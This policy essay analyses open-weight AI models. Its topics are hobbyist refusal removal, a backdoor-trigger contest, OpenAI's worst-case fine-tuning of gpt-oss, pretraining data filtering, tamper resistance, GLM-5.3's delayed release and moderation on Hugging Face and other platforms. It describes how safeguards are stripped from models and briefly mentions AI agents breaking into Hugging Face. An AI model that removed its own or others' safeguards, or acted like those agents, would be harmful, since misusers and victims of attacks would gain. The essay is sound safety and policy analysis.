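Entrants needed access to model weights in a 2024 contest that researchers at ETH Zürich helped to organise. The organisers trained five copies of a Llama 2 model so that a different secret phrase would switch off each copy's refusals, and entrants had to find the phrases. Some of the best entries compared the copies. Because all five came from the same original, the vocabulary entries whose weights differed most were likely to be part of a secret phrase. A university team from EPFL in Lausanne won. People who download models from strangers face a similar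 problem, although they seldom have near-identical copies to compare.

Hobbyists have also helped by checking each other's claims. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran an AI writing company, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tune that he called the world's top open-source model. Within days, others reported much lower scores than he had. Some compared the uploaded weights with Meta's and concluded that the model came from Llama 3, not the newer Llama 3.1 that Shumer had named. Shumer apologised, and the model's trainer later found a fault in the program that had produced some of the original scores.

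A commercial testing firm, Artificial Analysis, also got poor results from Reflection 70B, so the exaggerated scores would have come to light without amateurs. But discovering that the stated parent model was wrong required comparing the weights. People with no official role did this in only a few days, and they would have found it much harder to check a false claim about a closed model.

Stripped models can also produce the harmful answers that companies need for testing filters meant to catch such answers. At the average compliance rates Sokhansanj measured, collecting 1,000 harmful answers would take about 5,200 requests to unmodified models (1,000 ÷ 0.192) but only 1,250 to stripped ones (1,000 ÷ 0.8). Unmodified models would also answer mainly on subjects where their refusals are weakest, so the tests would include few answers on the subjects that matter most.

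The same reasoning applies to simulated attacks, which NPR's sources listed among the legitimate uses. SC Media reported in September 2026 that a company was selling access to stripped models, including a version of GLM-5.3, for red-teaming and testing agents. One of its founders argued that defenders have to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared such models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm.

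Such models are needed, but it is less clear that hobbyists need to publish them. Large developers do this kind of work with versions of their own models that they haven't trained to refuse. A security firm without such a version can strip an open-weight model itself and keep the result private. A public download mainly helps small teams that lack the time or skill to do this, and no one has measured how much it improves their filters.

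### The case against giving much credit

The strongest of these examples relied heavily on training and mentors. MATS supported the people behind the refusal direction, the glitch tokens and the small misaligned models. Among the interpretability discoveries, only the logit lens looks like the work of an amateur acting alone, and it didn't involve modifying a model. Hobbyists' most widely used contribution, YaRN, made models more capable. These examples are therefore better evidence for the value of open weights than for the value of hobbyists' work.

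Mentoring programmes can give newcomers real research problems because anyone can download a model and experiment on it. This is partly why Arditi could do serious work as an independent researcher. Some people start by tinkering and later join such programmes, but there are no good figures on how many, so it would be a mistake to rely heavily on this route into research.

Most modified models lead to no published findings. Few people who make stripped models seem to be attempting research, and converting someone else's model to a smaller format adds even less to public knowledge.

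Hobbyist modification can be worthwhile even with a low success rate, because a single discovery can matter more than thousands of failures. Researchers also learn from models whose makers published nothing about them. Sokhansanj, Han and Takahashi, and Fafuła all used models that other people had modified. But counting this as a benefit is somewhat circular, because much of that research measures the damage that modification does to safeguards, and there would be less need for it if fewer people published models stripped of them. This research is better evidence for letting researchers study modified models than for encouraging more people to make them.

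A harder objection is that vetted access might have been enough. With vetted access, a developer keeps its weights private and lets approved researchers study the model, perhaps on the developer's own computers. Governments already have something like this, as the CAISI and UK AISI tests of Kimi K3 and the American closed models show. If approved researchers could also read and alter a model's internal activity, they could repeat most of the experiments in Arditi's paper without anyone publishing the weights.

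Getting approval from developers would have been difficult in practice. Arditi's 13 models came from four companies, two of them Chinese, so the team would have needed four agreements before it could show that the result held across developers. Perhaps no company would have approved an anonymous blogger like nostalgebraist. Vetting works best for people with an established reputation and a clear proposal, but Arditi's team changed its approach during the project. It set out to trace the individual components behind refusal and turned to directions only when that gave little insight.

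Independence is another problem. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. Researchers who depend on a developer's permission may hesitate to embarrass that developer. Government testing only partly solves this. A US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a benchmarking process for cyber abilities, but the process is classified, so it will be of little use to outside researchers.

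AISI has better access to closed models than almost anyone, yet it still says that some safety research requires access to weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. This claim is somewhat more credible because the same document warns that open release creates a lasting risk of misuse. However, such research doesn't necessarily require public release, since a government institute could obtain weights under a confidential agreement.

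*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion piece from 2026, argues more broadly that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". The glitch tokens support this, since research on open models exposed a fault in closed ones that OpenAI could then fix. The refusal direction supports it less well, because although publishing it helped developers understand the weakness in their next models, they couldn't repair the copies people had already downloaded.

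These studies used models far smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The logit lens was developed on GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights. The smallest of the misaligned models had half a billion, and Arditi's largest model had 72 billion. This research gives a strong reason to keep small and older models open, and hobbyists mostly use those models too. It gives a weaker reason to publish the weights of the most capable new models, where vetted access could cover more of the research and the possible harm is greater.

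This compromise would fail if important safety problems appeared only in the most capable models and approved researchers were too few, or too constrained, to find them. Findings from small models don't always carry over to larger ones. Han and Takahashi's repair, for example, worked much better on small Llama models than on a larger Qwen model. A fair trial of vetted access would give independent researchers the same internal access they have to open models, let them publish without the developer's approval, and compare their findings with what the public found in open-weight models of similar ability.

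## What developers can do before they release weights

Before release, the developer can still change the model's files, from which every future copy will be made, or decide not to publish them. AISI notes that the developer permanently loses this control after release. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 quantised copies and 3 fine-tunes. A hosting site can delete its own pages, but nobody can correct all of those copies at once.

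Developers also have no agreed rule for when a model is safe enough to publish. *Beyond the Binary* compared their practices and found large differences between companies and between countries.

### Testing the worst case

People can modify an open-weight model before misusing it. Developers have usually estimated the risk of a release by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests, which doesn't account for such changes. OpenAI therefore trained a version of its larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the original in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

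OpenAI's researchers imagined someone who wanted to misuse gpt-oss and had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained a version of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions and search the web. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

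They compared the results with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI rates a model's ability in biology "High" if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats, and it had judged o3 to be below that level.

Refusals fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. It generally scored higher than the other open-weight models, mostly by small margins.

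The hacking results barely improved. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals added nothing. Without hints, no version could complete any of five simulated network attacks. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, rather than for reasons specific to security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Someone studying downloaded software in private could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would risk detection.

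OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model hadn't reached High in either field. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, took part in four further biology tests. On average the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues also thank SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang for feedback, but the main text of their paper doesn't include these reviewers' recommendations. The published outside evidence therefore consists of test scores, and OpenAI, which was planning to release gpt-oss, judged that those scores were low enough.

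Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because they didn't retrain the rival open-weight models. But they may also have understated how capable gpt-oss could become, because their training data was limited. GLM-5.3 is a reason to take that possible understatement seriously. Z.ai made it by giving the base model of GLM-5.2 more and better training, and it completed 105 of 869 exploit tasks within two hours, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai probably spent far more than OpenAI's imagined misuser could, but the improvement shows that a model with disappointing results after one round of training may still become much more capable with further training.

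Developers who judge each new model by comparing it with existing ones can also approve a series of releases that are dangerous in total. Suppose each new model scores 3 points above the best open-weight model available. Each release adds little marginal risk, but ten releases raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

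Honest users lose nothing if a model passes such a test, but if it fails, they may get the weights later or never. Small developers may be unable to afford the test, so requiring one on OpenAI's scale could leave open releases to the richest companies. OpenAI sensibly kept the retrained model private and described its methods only in general terms, but this makes it hard for outside researchers to check the result, so they have to trust the company's account.

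### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but this had no substantial effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stricter filter. The researchers, mostly from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. To keep the experiment safe, they targeted knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, such as how researchers modify viruses.

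In one study, researchers used a language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Their strong filter removed every document containing two or more of those terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A weaker version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final stage of training, which reduced the share of that stage's documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

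The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and reasoning but much worse on the targeted biology. Someone who always chose the longest answer would get 46% on the original four-option test, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

Training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, for up to 10,000 steps, largely failed to restore the missing knowledge, whereas people could undo earlier defences within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore it either, so a hobbyist is unlikely to bring it back by accident.

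However, 10,000 steps of retraining takes little computing power. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per processor-hour. Good data is probably the greater obstacle. The test and its training material cost over $200,000 to create, and a set of truly dangerous documents might be harder to assemble.

The filter's main weakness is that a model can use facts it never learned if someone includes them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. Another defence, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood retraining and supplied text together. An agent with a search tool can find such text itself. The researchers point out that a person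 could use the same search tool without the model, which limits the uplift. The uplift may be greater for someone who can find a paper but needs help to understand it.

Filtering training data is also better at limiting what a model knows than at changing how it behaves. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from producing toxic answers or trying to help with harmful requests. If someone strips the refusals from a filtered model, it may attempt every answer but get the dangerous ones wrong, a benefit that a compliance test wouldn't measure.

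Later research suggests that developers can strengthen the effect of filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text from the pre-training data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. In a model with a billion weights, restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, although the largest had only 1.8 billion weights. The developers of two biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already exclude data on many viruses from training.

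Filtering most hurts honest users interested in the filtered subjects. The strong filter treated "pathogen" as a suspicious term, so it could easily have removed a page about hospital hygiene. A hobbyist building a study aid for virology students would have to supply the missing papers in the prompt, which works for the same reason it works for a misuser. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently, but that doing so would be expensive for an outsider. The developer could then offer a fuller version to trusted users, but an amateur working alone would probably have trouble qualifying.

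Someone also has to decide what counts as dangerous. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress any information a developer or government dislikes. Hobbyists can reverse a refusal they consider political, but restoring history the model never learned would be much harder.

### Whether filtering can work for hacking

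Filtering training data is less promising against hacking than against biological misuse. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. But a model that can read a large program, work out why it fails and test a fix already has most of the skills needed to find a security flaw. Removing everything that teaches those skills would make the model useless for programming.

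The training of GLM-5.3 supports this view. Its cybersecurity improvement came entirely after pre-training, so stricter filtering of pre-training documents couldn't have directly prevented it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, but that its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. Leaving out those exercises would probably have made the model weaker at hacking, though it might have gained some of the ability from ordinary coding tasks anyway.

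The gpt-oss failures support the same conclusion. If poor use of time and tools limited the model, a later model that handles long tasks better should also be better at hacking, even if its developer adds no security material.

Developers could still filter detailed accounts of particular attacks from the training data and avoid training models to carry them out. This would leave security researchers with a weaker tool for testing defences. Someone planning an attack could also give an agent the missing documents, and a model that is good at programming would probably use them.

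### Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper resistance is meant to keep a safeguard working after someone deliberately changes the weights, or at least to make the safeguard harder to remove. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick prompts well. Developers can therefore hope to make removal harder but cannot count on preventing it.

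Making safeguards expensive to remove is less of a deterrent than it seems, because hobbyists share modified models. If removing a model's safeguards takes $10,000 of work, few people will do it, but one of them can upload the result for everyone else to download free. The safeguards therefore have to withstand the most capable person willing to publish a modified version, rather than the average user.

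In an October 2025 study of abliteration, Agnihotri and colleagues compared versions of a small model (1.7 billion weights) that differed in the safety measures used in pre-training. One version learned only from text a filter rated safe. Others also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, from labels marking harmful material, or from examples of refusals. The full version combined all of these. The researchers gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after abliteration.

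The full version kept most of its refusals and lost the fewest of any version with this safety training. The version with filtered and rewritten text but no labels or refusal examples at first refused more harmful requests than any other version, then lost many of those refusals. An assessor who tested only the original models would have wrongly picked it as the safest. Agnihotri and colleagues think that combining methods spreads the safeguards through the model, so removing one direction does less damage.

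This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one way of removing refusals, on one small family of models. Alibaba's Qwen3 also lost no refusals in the experiment, although hobbyists have published many Qwen models with refusals removed. The editing may have been less effective than what hobbyists do, in which case the full version could look more robust than it is.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple, well-known methods could defeat leading defences of this kind.

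Those defences also generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions, so honest users get a less useful model even though a determined misuser can remove the protection. A defence that interferes with retraining could also hinder people whose legitimate data looks harmful, such as a volunteer training a filter on abusive comments. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem, since they often need to switch off refusals to study how refusals work. A defence that stops only people with little skill or money will stop many hobbyists but not a well-funded criminal group.

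### Delaying or withholding the weights

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, saying that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions, according to Axios. It published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly delayed a release for safety reasons before, according to eWeek.

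The two-week delay gave defenders a short head start. When Z.ai announced the model, it also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. Two weeks is enough to fix some serious flaws, but many organisations take much longer to install the fixes, which leaves time for attacks like the one in the Firefox experiment.

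The delay could do less to make the model itself safer. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is stored in the weights, so a person running the model at home can leave out the other two. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model after release.

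The refusal training seems to have achieved little. The released model refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Fasano and colleagues found simple ways to bypass its safeguards. The model might have refused even less without the extra two weeks, but the *GLM-5.3* model card gives no before-and-after results. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay accomplished.

Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance, which made it harder to act on a bad result because doing so would have broken a public commitment. It would have been better to announce conditions for release, such as a minimum score on an outside safety test, and leave the date open.

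Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 sets one lasting condition. A company that sells access to the model must first pass a Z.ai security review if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. This doesn't affect hobbyists, but it also exempts small hosts that might be willing to serve criminals.

The delay made little difference to hobbyists. Even the most heavily compressed copy takes up 217 gigabytes, so few of them could have run the model at home on the first day. Independent security researchers outside the partner programme had to wait two weeks to work with the weights, which seems reasonable if the time did help defenders.

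Withholding the weights permanently would give much more protection, but it would also have much greater drawbacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Registration keeps monitoring in place, but it may exclude amateurs who don't belong to an organisation, and it lets the company decide which defensive work to allow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, leading American models declined to help with the investigation, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2.

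Power would become more concentrated if every developer withheld its best model. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers preventing that concentration the clearest argument for open models. If only one developer withheld its model, a rival might publish something similar within months, but the delay would still give defenders far more time to prepare than the two weeks Z.ai allowed.

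## What hosting platforms can do

A developer can't recall published weights, but most people get modified models from a few large websites, which can refuse to host them. Hugging Face is the largest. Civitai specialises in image models, Ollama supplies models to people who run its software at home, and GitHub stores code, including the programs that people build around stripped models. These companies can make a model harder to find or download, but they can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

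### From warning labels to blocked files

After reviewing a report, Hugging Face may ask the uploader for changes, take a page out of its rankings, add a "Not for All Audiences" tag, remove the files, restrict interactions, or suspend or close the account. These options come from its content policy, as quoted in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Hosts can also restrict access to downloads or block re-uploads of known files.

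| Measure | Effect | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Warns visitors, but the download still works | Almost none, though a label also helps people search for stripped models |
| Age or identity gate | Puts off casual visitors and can record who downloaded the file | Loss of privacy; automated downloads may fail |
| Removal from search | Hides the page from people who don't have a link | Uploaders lose their audience, perhaps without knowing why |
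| Takedown | Ends downloads from that page | Projects that rely on the file break, and researchers can't test it |
| Account ban | Removes everything the person uploaded | Their ordinary models disappear too |
| Fingerprint block | Stops anyone uploading an identical file | Very little, unless the list contains a mistake |

How many people a download gate deters depends on what users must do to pass it. Stokel-Walker found a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions, which would deter hardly anyone. Checking identity documents would deter far more people, but many of those people chose to run models at home for privacy, and the host would hold a list of everyone who requested a stripped model. A single person who passed the check could also upload the file elsewhere.

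Banning an account can remove many models besides the targeted ones. Closing the account of the third-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs data would remove about 70 other models for each stripped copy. Hugging Face could instead delete only the 364 pages that hold those copies.

Fingerprints are much more precise. A file keeps its fingerprint when it is renamed, but gets a completely different one if a single weight changes. Blocking by fingerprint therefore works well against people who re-upload a likeness add-on under a new name, but poorly against quantised copies. Hugging Face could presumably have caught Civitai's deleted models at upload with the list that 404 Media's reporter used to trace them.

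### Three hard cases

According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". If someone uploads a model with its refusals removed and doesn't state a purpose, the removal doesn't show that anyone designed it for those purposes. The policy also bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". If that covered every model that could write such code on request, Hugging Face would also have to remove the original GLM-5.3, which refused none of Irregular's attack tasks.

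A less prominent clause fits this case better because it requires uploaders to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use their content to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals comes close to doing the opposite. However, it isn't clear who must follow the clause. ConductAtlas applies it to all users in its summary but labels it as a rule for Australian users in its index.

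If the uploader markets the same model for attacks, the breach is much clearer. Some doubt remains, because security testers also call their authorised work "offensive" and the policy bans only unauthorised access. The uploader can also rewrite the description without changing the weights. Hugging Face would then treat two identical files differently because of their descriptions, which makes sense only as a rule about advertising. Such a rule keeps the site from directing beginners to attack tools, but it doesn't limit what the available models can do.

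The policy bans sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, but an add-on that reproduces a real person's likeness contains no pictures, and people can use it for satire as well as pornography. The purpose is obvious if the file name specifies a pornographic base model, but if the uploader calls it "test model", a moderator has to run it or match its fingerprint to learn whom it depicts.

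Hugging Face could ban every likeness model made without the person's consent, so that it would not have to guess what each model is for. It already has the power to do this. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes a clause that lets it moderate content outside the listed categories, with consent as "a core value". A general ban would prevent some political satire, but models of private individuals made without their consent have hardly any legitimate use.

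### Hugging Face's record

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had several stripped models on the site, and that other accounts were openly offering models for cyber attacks. The company didn't respond when he asked why it had removed one and not the others. Perhaps only the removed model had been reported. A rule change can't be the reason, because the policy is dated April 2025 and ConductAtlas had recorded no change by 21 October 2026.

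The removal probably did little for security, since people who lost access to the stripped version could get much the same help from the official one.

An earlier case looks worse. In late 2023, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, but still hosted equivalent models of Joe Biden. A co-founder who removed one of them said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own. Both reasons apply equally to the Biden models. Only weeks before, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking its site, which raised the suspicion that the company was trying to please Beijing. The timing doesn't prove this, since a company that waits for complaints will remove whatever people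 complain about. But relying on complaints also gives organised complainants, including governments, a good deal of influence.

Two days after AI Forensics published its deepfake audit, Senator Maggie Hassan responded with a letter to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked how the company reviews image-editing pages before they go public, how many it has removed, and how people can report that someone used a hosted tool to make sexual images of them. She asked for answers by 20 August. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published a reply.

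Hassan also asked about the company's reported statements to the press, in which it acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools and said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. The second claim is plainly true of models that people download, but less convincing for the demonstration pages, which people use on Hugging Face's own site. Each page is a separate program, so one filter might not work for all of them, but Hugging Face could refuse to promote an image editor unless its code included a check. AI Forensics used a language model to look for such checks on nearly 500 pages, and the company could do the same.

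Hugging Face is large, but checking the whole site for a known pattern, such as a fingerprint, takes little effort. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model pages in November and found five that carried malicious software. The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. Two were advertised as "uncensored", so the targets included people looking for models without refusals. Missing refusals are harder to recognise than hidden software because they don't show up until someone runs the model.

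In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal was still pending on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), though some reports already describe it as complete. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

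Huang promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer and suggests that Nvidia could improve the site's safety, but his announcement doesn't mention stripped models. Nvidia benefits when people share models freely, but it also needs US government permission for many exports, which could make it more responsive to a senator's letter than Hugging Face has been.

### Civitai and the payment processors

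Payment processors were able to push Civitai into its May 2025 ban on likeness models because a site that sells to the public can't easily operate without them. Their pressure achieved what years of complaints hadn't, but it is an unreliable way to make rules. Processors have much less power over a free archive or an anonymous forum. They answer to neither the uploaders nor the people in the pictures, and a processor that wants to avoid scandal has no reason to protect satire or legal erotica.

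The way Civitai carried out the ban helped people get round it. 404 Media reported that the company gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before removing their models, and that users organised an archiving effort on the chat service Discord. Civitai could have stopped public downloads immediately and still been fair to uploaders who had lost their own copies by letting them retrieve their files.

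Volunteers gave generic names to the copies they uploaded to Hugging Face, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that anyone could locate them by searching the archive with a public tool. Removing pages from a site's own search does little to hide them once someone has built an index elsewhere.

Transformer also found a sexual model with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, which had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. It was there before Civitai's ban, so not all such models had moved to Hugging Face because of the ban. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, the company removed some of the models but left others that appeared to break the same rule. The most prolific uploaders kept their accounts. A spokeswoman asked people to report such content, which is consistent with *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), in which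 Hugging Face said it would intervene in disputes between users and uploaders "only when necessary". That approach suits licence disputes, but a woman whose likeness someone has uploaded under a meaningless name may never learn that there is anything to report.

### What a mass takedown would leave

For text models, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* makes it possible to calculate the effect of a large takedown. The three biggest redistributors had 2,905, 936 and 364 copies of stripped models:

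2,905 + 936 + 364 = 4,205 copies

8,164 − 4,205 = 3,959 copies left

All 3,471 originals would also remain. Hugging Face would have deleted 36% of the pages holding originals or copies, leaving 7,430 before anyone re-uploaded anything. Part of this reduction has already happened, because the account with 936 copies has disappeared from the site since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face removed the account or the owner left.

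Hobbyists could replace the 4,205 lost copies in four or five months at their peak rate in early 2026, when they were uploading between 879 and 1,077 stripped models and copies a month. The people who archived Civitai's models re-uploaded more than 5,000 in about two months. Text models are much larger than likeness add-ons, and 4,205 copies at 4 gigabytes each would fill about 17 terabytes. But nobody needs to have saved the old copies, since anyone can convert a surviving original again.

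Hugging Face could target the originals instead. The 22 most prolific producers made 31% of them, or about 1,080, so closing those accounts would leave about 2,400. If Hugging Face also closed the three redistributors' accounts, more than half of all the pages would remain. 10a Labs concludes that removing one page doesn't remove the model, because copies survive in other accounts and formats and on other sites.

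If a host taking down a model also deleted every descendant it could trace through model cards, many uploaders would stop naming the parent model on their cards, which they write themselves. The policy would therefore work only at first, and researchers would lose their main way of tracing modified models. Ordinary users would also find it harder to learn what they were downloading.

Removing the most downloaded accounts could reduce downloads more than it reduces the number of pages. Twenty accounts received most of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data, so removing them would interrupt most downloads. The lasting reduction would be smaller, because many people would switch to another page.

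### Ollama and GitHub

Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face. 10a Labs infers that developers use whatever is easiest to install. But the 43% overstates how much developers rely on Ollama's collection of models, because Ollama's software also runs models from other sources.

One family of stripped models powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama's collection, where the family is available by default. If Ollama dropped the family, people who already had the model would be unaffected, and a developer could switch to another model with a small edit. But many people never change a default. Ollama could make a model with its refusals intact the easier choice and keep the stripped one available to anyone who looked for it, which would inconvenience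 honest users very little.

There is much less public evidence about how Ollama enforces its rules than about how Hugging Face does. In the November malware case, one infected model was still available on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled its copies.

GitHub has the most experience with tools that serve both attackers and defenders. In March 2021 it removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. Microsoft owns GitHub, so many security specialists saw a conflict of interest. A few months later, GitHub rewrote its rules to explicitly allow security research, including working exploits, while reserving the right to restrict code that attackers were using in active attacks. Whether attackers are using the code is a better test than a project's name because it depends on evidence of harm. Platforms that applied this test would leave most programs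 built on stripped models alone, since hardly any have been linked to an attack.

Takedowns on GitHub are also easy to undo. Code takes up far less space than weights, and other users had already made about 1,800 copies of the 1,643 applications on GitHub. Takedowns of the automated tools that remove refusals would be similarly easy to undo.

### Who gives up when a model disappears

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the stripped models on Hugging Face are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the results to everyone is different. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, thinks the benefits of stripped models don't outweigh the risks. She also points out that whoever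 releases one loses control of it. If she is right, large hosts should refuse such models at upload, because a takedown comes after the first downloads.

How much a platform achieves by refusing to host a model depends on who gives up trying to get it. Suppose 1,000 people a month download a stripped text model, and 20 of them intend serious harm. After a takedown, half of the other 980 give up, but only a quarter of the 20 do, because they are more determined. The takedown stops 5 people who meant harm and 490 who didn't. Now suppose 1,000 people download a likeness add-on, and 600 of them want sexual images of the person it depicts. If a quarter of those 600 give up after a takedown, it stops 150 of them. The same modest obstacle is therefore much easier to justify for likeness add-ons, even though neither takedown comes close to removing the file from the internet.

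How much a takedown slows people down also depends on the model's size. Deleting a small stripped model delays people only briefly, since an automated tool can make another in minutes. Removing one as large as GLM-5.3 would be harder to reverse because few people have the hardware to make another, though for the same reason few could have run it.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of celebrity-model downloads on Civitai before its ban with downloads of the copies that volunteers re-uploaded to Hugging Face. This would give a rough idea of how many people switched to Hugging Face to get the models. People had downloaded them from Civitai almost 600,000 times a month on average up to the end of 2024, and Hugging Face has download figures for the re-uploaded copies.

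Opponents of takedowns worry about who decides which models to remove. Weidmann called safety training "censorship" and said that most of the demand for models stripped of it came from legitimate research. He gave no figures, and he had an interest in saying so because he wrote a popular tool for removing safety training. But Woodward agrees that security professionals find such models useful. The removal of the Xi models, whatever the motive, is a fair example of what these opponents fear.

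Restrictions can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it investigate the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. But the model Hugging Face turned to was the ordinary version of GLM-5.2, with its refusals intact. The episode is therefore a good argument for hosting open-weight models, and a much weaker one for hosting versions without refusals.

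The other common objection to takedowns is that they push people towards hosts that nobody watches. Hugging Face has an address for complaints, a right of appeal and public download counts, while an archive on an anonymous forum has none of these. Almost everything known about the number of stripped models also comes from searching Hugging Face's pages. The objection would be stronger if Hugging Face acted consistently on what people found there. Smaller hosts are also harder for casual users to find, so some won't follow the models.

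Arditi wants a middle way between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no restrictions. A host could do this by testing uploads. In early 2026, producers were publishing about 338 stripped models a month, not counting copies. Sending each one 100 test requests would take 33,800 requests a month, and copies could be given the same result as their original. Hugging Face could then accept a model that wrote violent fiction or tested a network but still refused to help with explosives or child abuse. Some producers would train their models to pass the tests, and automatic judges make many mistakes, so a person would need to check the doubtful cases.

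Platforms could answer much of the complaint about arbitrary decisions by publishing their reasons for each removal. Uploaders already have some protection, because the policy archived by ConductAtlas lets them take a dispute to an independent settlement body under EU law. People depicted in likeness models need a faster remedy, because the longer a file stays up, the more people can download copies that no host can delete.

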